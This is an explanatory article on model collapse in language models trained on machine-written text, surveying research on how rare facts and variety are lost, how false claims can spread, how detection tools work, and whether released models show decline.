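In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trace collapse to three sources of error that can build up from one generation of models to the next.

Rare facts can disappear mainly because every sample is finite. Suppose one statement in every 1,000 gives a certain fact, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model then writes 1,000 statements to train its successor, the chance that none of them gives the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case the successor can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model that learns only from the successor's text.

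If the fact survives, the risk of losing it is similar in the next generation. After ten generations it has disappeared in about 84% of cases. In the other 16% it is, on average, about six times as common as at the start, because the average over all cases stays at 1 in 1,000. Copying therefore makes some rare statements more common and erases others, whether they are true or false.

The same loss happens with numbers. Suppose a model represents people's heights with a bell curve, generates 100 heights from it, and fits a new curve to them by choosing the one that makes them most probable (maximum likelihood). The new curve's variance, a measure of its spread, is 1% too small on average, because the heights in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the original curve's mean. If each new curve generates the next 100 heights, 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the variance, or about 37%, remains on average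 after 100 generations. A few runs with unusually wide curves raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. With 10,000 heights per generation, 99% of the variance would remain on average.

Correcting the 1% bias keeps the variance steady on average across runs, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that if the sample size stays fixed, the variance in an individual run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that individual runs matter more than the average because a developer trains only one sequence of models.

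A model can also be too simple for its data. A single bell curve fitted to the heights of a group of toddlers and adults will produce many heights typical of ten-year-olds, even though the group contains none, and a larger sample wouldn't help. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the next model can copy a single bell curve exactly, but it can combine with the other errors.

The third source is imperfect optimisation. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training may not find the weights that match the data best.

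The way software picks words adds a further distortion. Lowering the temperature makes the software favour likely words more than the model's probabilities justify. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that this bias would make even a perfect model produce unrepresentative text.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then gave it each 64-token passage from the collection and had it write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next generation of the model on the text it wrote, and repeated the process for later generations.

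In the researchers' best-known example, the prompt was about medieval church towers. The original model, which they had fine-tuned only on real Wikipedia articles, already contradicted itself by describing an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". The first generation still wrote normal sentences, but put a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The ninth responded with a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. Readers are much less likely to believe that list than the earlier errors.

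When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because these models also went through their training data ten times instead of five. The experiment also used beam search, which looks for a likely continuation instead of drawing words at random, and this probably made rare material disappear faster.

Repetitive text wasn't the whole explanation. The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

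### Adding text instead of replacing it

In most of the early experiments, each model's output replaced the previous training data, whereas on the web, new pages join old ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements by pretraining a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the old ones, the next model was worse at predicting stories like the originals. When the new stories were added to the old ones, later models did as well as the first or better.

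Part of the benefit could have come from having more text. To check, the researchers replaced all the stories each time but let the machine-written collection grow to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A simpler case shows why keeping the old data helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Each fitted line generates new data with some random noise, and the next line is a fit to either the new data alone or all the data so far. If the first line has an average error of *c*, the errors after *n* generations are

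replacing: *c* × *n*

adding: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch, for example, is only a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the line a tenth as far. The error depends on the square of that distance, so the batch adds a hundredth as much error. The table gives the errors as multiples of *c*.

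| Generation | New data replace the old | Growing amounts of new data replace the old | New data join the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Other mathematical work supports the distinction. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that a simple language model will collapse if trained only on machine-written data, but can avoid collapse if such data stay below a certain share of a mixture. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, shows that regression and bell-curve models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the old data remain in use.

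GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so even the first small model learned only from machine-written text. It worked well because its source was good and didn't change. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) offers a theory in which a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as none of that information comes from an unstable source, though a stable source can still be wrong.

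Keeping old data doesn't always work as well as it did with the stories. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated pictures of faces, it only slowed the decline. The pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that with low-temperature sampling, a single output can come to dominate the data even when the original data remain.

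### What counts as collapse?

The most pessimistic result is from *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which found that a larger training set may no longer improve a model if as little as 1% of the data is machine-made.

A small share of contaminated data can matter even in a very large data set. Suppose 99% of the measurements in a collection of heights are right on average and 1% are 10 centimetres too high. The contaminated measurements raise the average by 0.1 centimetres, however many measurements there are. Random error hides this bias in a small collection but averages out in a huge one, so the contamination accounts for more of the remaining error as the data set grows.

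Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models can make the problem worse. Beyond a certain size, which can be extremely large for big data sets, increasing the size further may reduce the problem but not remove it. Their theory concerns regression, so the 1% figure isn't a safety limit for chatbots.

This result is consistent with the one about adding data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say the model has avoided collapse because its error stops growing, settling at 1.64 times its original size. Someone who compares it with a model trained on the same amount of real data could say it has collapsed, because its error is higher and more data won't remove the difference.

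Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some incompatible. The definitions include any rise in error, an error that grows without limit, the loss of rare data, the loss of nearly all variety, and the appearance of invented data. Two teams looked at the same graph of an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and the other saw evidence that adding data had prevented collapse.

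Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise an earlier version of Shumailov's paper for switching between definitions. In its bell-curve example, the error grows without limit because the mean drifts away from the true value, not because the curve loses variety. In its language experiment, the models got worse but did not keep declining. Perplexity rose at first, then settled 12.5 to 50% above the first model's level.

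Schaeffer and colleagues expect that future models won't become useless, because developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it better. Meta, for example, used 1.4 trillion tokens to train its first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but don't know how much or how fast. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both this paper and the one on adding data, so the two papers aren't independent judgements.

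They add that total collapse would be very slow. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the number of generations it takes grows with the amount of data. With the quadrillion or so tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing collapse begin. But rare facts can disappear in a single generation. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that variance typically takes an extremely large number of generations to become negligible, yet their image generators went from producing new pictures to copying training images after only several generations.

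### One outside data point

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the preprint of a paper published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, proves that certain models always collapse if they learn by maximum likelihood from their own output alone. Adding one outside data point in each generation can prevent collapse in these models, even if they generate an enormous amount of their own data.

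Preventing collapse by adding real data, which a Tom's Guide headline called "a simple fix", doesn't make a model accurate. Suppose a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads. In each generation, it simulates thousands of flips, adds one flip of the real coin and makes a new estimate from the total. With no real flips, the estimate would eventually get stuck at 0% or 100%. With one per generation, it never gets stuck permanently, but the formula of Jangjoo and colleagues implies that after many generations it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With 100 real flips per generation, it would stay within about 7 percentage points of the true 50% most of the time.

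The proof covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes bell curves and coin flips. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate under very different conditions, with far more adjustable numbers than the theory assumes. Even within exponential families, the remedy depends on the model and the source of the outside data. Marsili told ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, that the study examines "a simple and stylised process".

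A chatbot developer already has far more than one outside data point, but getting enough of them about each subject is difficult. A million new human-written pages about football wouldn't help a model retain the opening date of a small library.

### How a false claim comes to look well supported

Loss of variety and the spread of falsehood are different problems. If the Alder Street library opened in 1921, a model that goes from giving many different opening years to always answering 1921 has lost variety but become more accurate. It would lose just as much variety by always answering 1912, but every answer would be wrong. Variety is valuable in itself for poems or predictions, but a question about a date has one right answer.

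Copying does not favor the correct year. With repeated sampling from a fixed number of answers, only one year eventually remains, and each year's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The chatbot in the example gave 1912 a probability of 0.31 and 1921 0.22, so the wrong year, 1912, is more likely to remain than the correct one.

At a low temperature, 1912 wins much faster. A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratios between the probabilities. Suppose a model writes a very large number of statements about the library at this temperature, the next model learns their frequencies exactly, and the process repeats. If the least likely answers are spread thinly over many tokens, the shares change like this:

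| Text | 1912 (false) | 1921 (true) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's original probabilities | 31% | 22% | 47% |
| First model's output | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Second model's output | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| Third model's output | 93% | 6% | 1% |

A fourth model would then learn to give 1912 a probability of 93%. Nobody has found new evidence for that year, but the model can't distinguish a thousand pages based on one guess from a thousand based on separate research. Most of the usual warnings would disappear. The false date would no longer count as a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training data. The model's confidence would match its training text, and a developer who asked it twice would get 1912 both times in about 87% of cases. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the pages may all be worded differently.

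Keeping the old pages preserves the true date, but also the false one. Suppose there are two pages about the library, one with each year, and every new page copies the year from an existing page chosen at random. Whichever year is copied first gains a lasting advantage. The share of pages with the wrong year, 1912, could settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely, so there is a one in four chance that more than three-quarters of the pages will end up wrong.

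The error then looks like common knowledge. In practice, people can check a date in the library's records, and models can find the library's own page through search. The calculation leaves out these corrections, so the real outcome depends heavily on how many there are and when they happen.

### Fluent text with failing facts

A model can keep writing well while its knowledge gets worse. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, saw something like this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. They first trained it on about 28,000 human-written biographies, then had it write new ones, trained it further on those, and repeated the process five times. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in the other it wrote its own after seeing three real examples.

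The table compares perplexity, where lower is better, with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question.

| Training round | Perplexity, continuing | MMLU, continuing | Perplexity, from examples | MMLU, from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written text | 16.1 | 42.1% | 16.1 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 13.6 | 42.0% | 13.9 | 40.6% |
| 3 | 12.1 | 35.5% | 11.8 | 29.2% |
| 5 | 10.6 | 32.1% | 11.3 | 24.6% |

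By the fifth round, the model that wrote from examples scored no better than guessing, but a developer who looked only at perplexity would have seen steady improvement. The researchers measured perplexity on each round's training text, and a model gets better at predicting its own style with each round.

The machine-written text may not have caused the whole fall in knowledge. Training a small model only on biographies can also damage what it knows about other subjects, and the round with human-written biographies had already lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.1%. MMLU also tests reasoning, not just facts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that perplexity is a poor warning sign than that machine-written text destroys factual knowledge at this rate.

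Some damage appeared before the knowledge score changed much. Proskurina and colleagues had the model guess people's occupations from their biographies and compared its accuracy for men and women. Their measure of the gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round of continuing real biographies, and to 19.4 by the fifth. In the version with examples, it rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5.

Shabgahi and colleagues developed a more direct test of whether a model keeps the facts in its training text. They give the model the start of a passage, a true continuation and a false one, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The test separates knowledge from fluency, because a model that writes grammatical sentences can still do badly on it.

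Their experiment is also closer to real training than one in which models are trained only on their own text. At each of six stages, they added new human-written text, while the latest model regenerated everything from earlier stages. By the last stage, only about a sixth of the text was human-written. They couldn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. But developers don't normally rewrite their whole archive for each new model, so the experiment is harsher than ordinary practice in that respect.

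Based on experiments like these, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) warn in *SynthSentry* that fluency is the last thing a model loses. Someone reading a sample of a model's answers would notice the jackrabbits but might well miss a wrong date.

### Why developers use model output on purpose

Developers collect some machine-written text by accident, but they also produce it deliberately, partly because, as Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the supply of other training data is shrinking.

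The effect of training on model-written text depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports experiments with a single round of large-scale training. Mixing natural text with web text that a model had rephrased did no harm and often helped. Model-written text in the style of a textbook often made the trained model worse, even when most of the mixture was natural. This is probably because a model rephrasing a page can take the facts from it, while a model writing a textbook has to supply them from its own weights. The experiments don't show what would happen over repeated rounds of training.

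Machine-written text is most useful for training when a program can check it. Suppose a model solves a difficult equation in 40% of its attempts, and a checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. Of the solutions that pass, 0.40/(0.40 + 0.006), or about 98.5%, are correct. The next model can therefore learn from solutions that are much more accurate than the first model's unfiltered output. Running tests can filter model-written code in the same way, although weak tests let more mistakes through.

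No program can work out when a library opened. A developer could ask another model to check the date, but that model may have learned the same mistake. If it accepted every correct answer and half the wrong ones, only about 36% of the accepted answers would be correct, up from 22% before the check. Keeping the chatbot's most common answer would be worse, because that answer, 1912, is wrong. To check the date properly, someone has to find a reliable document, and the developer could then train on that document instead.

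Filtering has drawbacks even in mathematics. Problems that the model never solves drop out of the data, so the next model is trained less on them. A filter that checks only answers can also miss other properties of the text. Xie and Hu describe an experiment in which a model that preferred owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model trained on that data acquired the preference, even though the researchers had filtered the data. This happened only when both models started from the same original model, and the experiment involved a preference rather than a false belief.

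### Detecting machine-written training data

If developers could recognise machine-written text, they could limit its share of the training data or keep only the parts they had checked. Watermarks, hidden patterns that a model leaves in its text, would make it easier to recognise, but Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers use them. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) studies the harder case in which nobody knows whether a person or a model wrote each piece of text.

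SynthSentry, which Myakala and colleagues presented in September 2026, tries to judge a whole collection instead of single documents. It compares the collection with text from before the spread of language models, using three measures:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequency of phrases falls off from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is

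Machine-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and the three models tend to disagree less about it. SynthSentry combines these measures into a single score for how unusual the collection is.

SynthSentry's results so far are modest. In a test with 36 small collections of text, its score ranked them by their share of artificial text with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Vocabulary alone did better, at 0.97, but the artificial text consisted of repetitive sentences written by the researchers, which are easy to recognise by vocabulary. The researchers also tested text from four small language models, with 12 human-written and 12 machine-written documents for each. They haven't tested text from models trained on machine-written text, so it is unknown whether SynthSentry can detect collapse.

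The rate of false alarms depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. A threshold set by a simple method should have flagged 5% of clean collections, but it flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. A better method reduced this to about 4%. But most of these "clean" texts were templates, not real documents.

Removing suspicious text can also remove facts. The researchers hid eight invented facts in a small collection of text, 70% of it artificial, then removed different amounts and trained a model on what remained. Removing up to 60% made no difference to how many facts the model learned. Removing 75% deleted two of the facts in one version and three in the other. The artificial text hadn't stopped the model from learning the facts, so the test couldn't show any benefit from removing it.

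Screening a billion tokens took an estimated 3,700 to 7,000 hours on one processor core. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take millions of hours, although faster hardware and a quick first check would reduce that time considerably.

Even a perfect detector of model-written text would have the same limit as a filter on search results, because it would not show whether a sentence is true.

Shabgahi and colleagues change the training itself so that text doesn't need to be labeled. Models tend to give very high probabilities to words in their own output, so the researchers ignore any token that the model already predicts with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Ordinary training would keep making the model more certain of those tokens. With this change, their models could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much machine-written data before collapse began. The method could stop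 a model from becoming ever more certain of its own mistakes, but it wouldn't screen out another model's mistake if the model being trained gave it a low probability.

### Is collapse visible in released models?

Released models show no sign of dramatic collapse. They can recall more facts than earlier models could, and the best model's error rate on a difficult test of facts fell from about 40% to 12% in a year, even as machine-written text spread across the web. If such text quickly ruined every model trained on it, error rates like this one should have risen.

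But rising scores don't prove that machine-written text is harmless, because larger models, better filtering and more training could have outweighed any damage. To measure the damage, a developer would have to compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with recent machine-written pages and one without. General tests could also miss losses in subjects they barely cover. The most informative test would be to ask every new model the same questions about facts that few people write about, including some questions for which a false answer has become common online.

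Shumailov told Science News that collapse is unlikely to reach users of large companies' products, because they check their data closely and would notice problems early. People who build models on a smaller scale are at greater risk. They may have no archive of older text and may fine-tune a model on another chatbot's answers because that is the cheapest data available. Large companies' checks are also better at finding a general decline than a single wrong date, which could spread from model to model without lowering any score that developers track.
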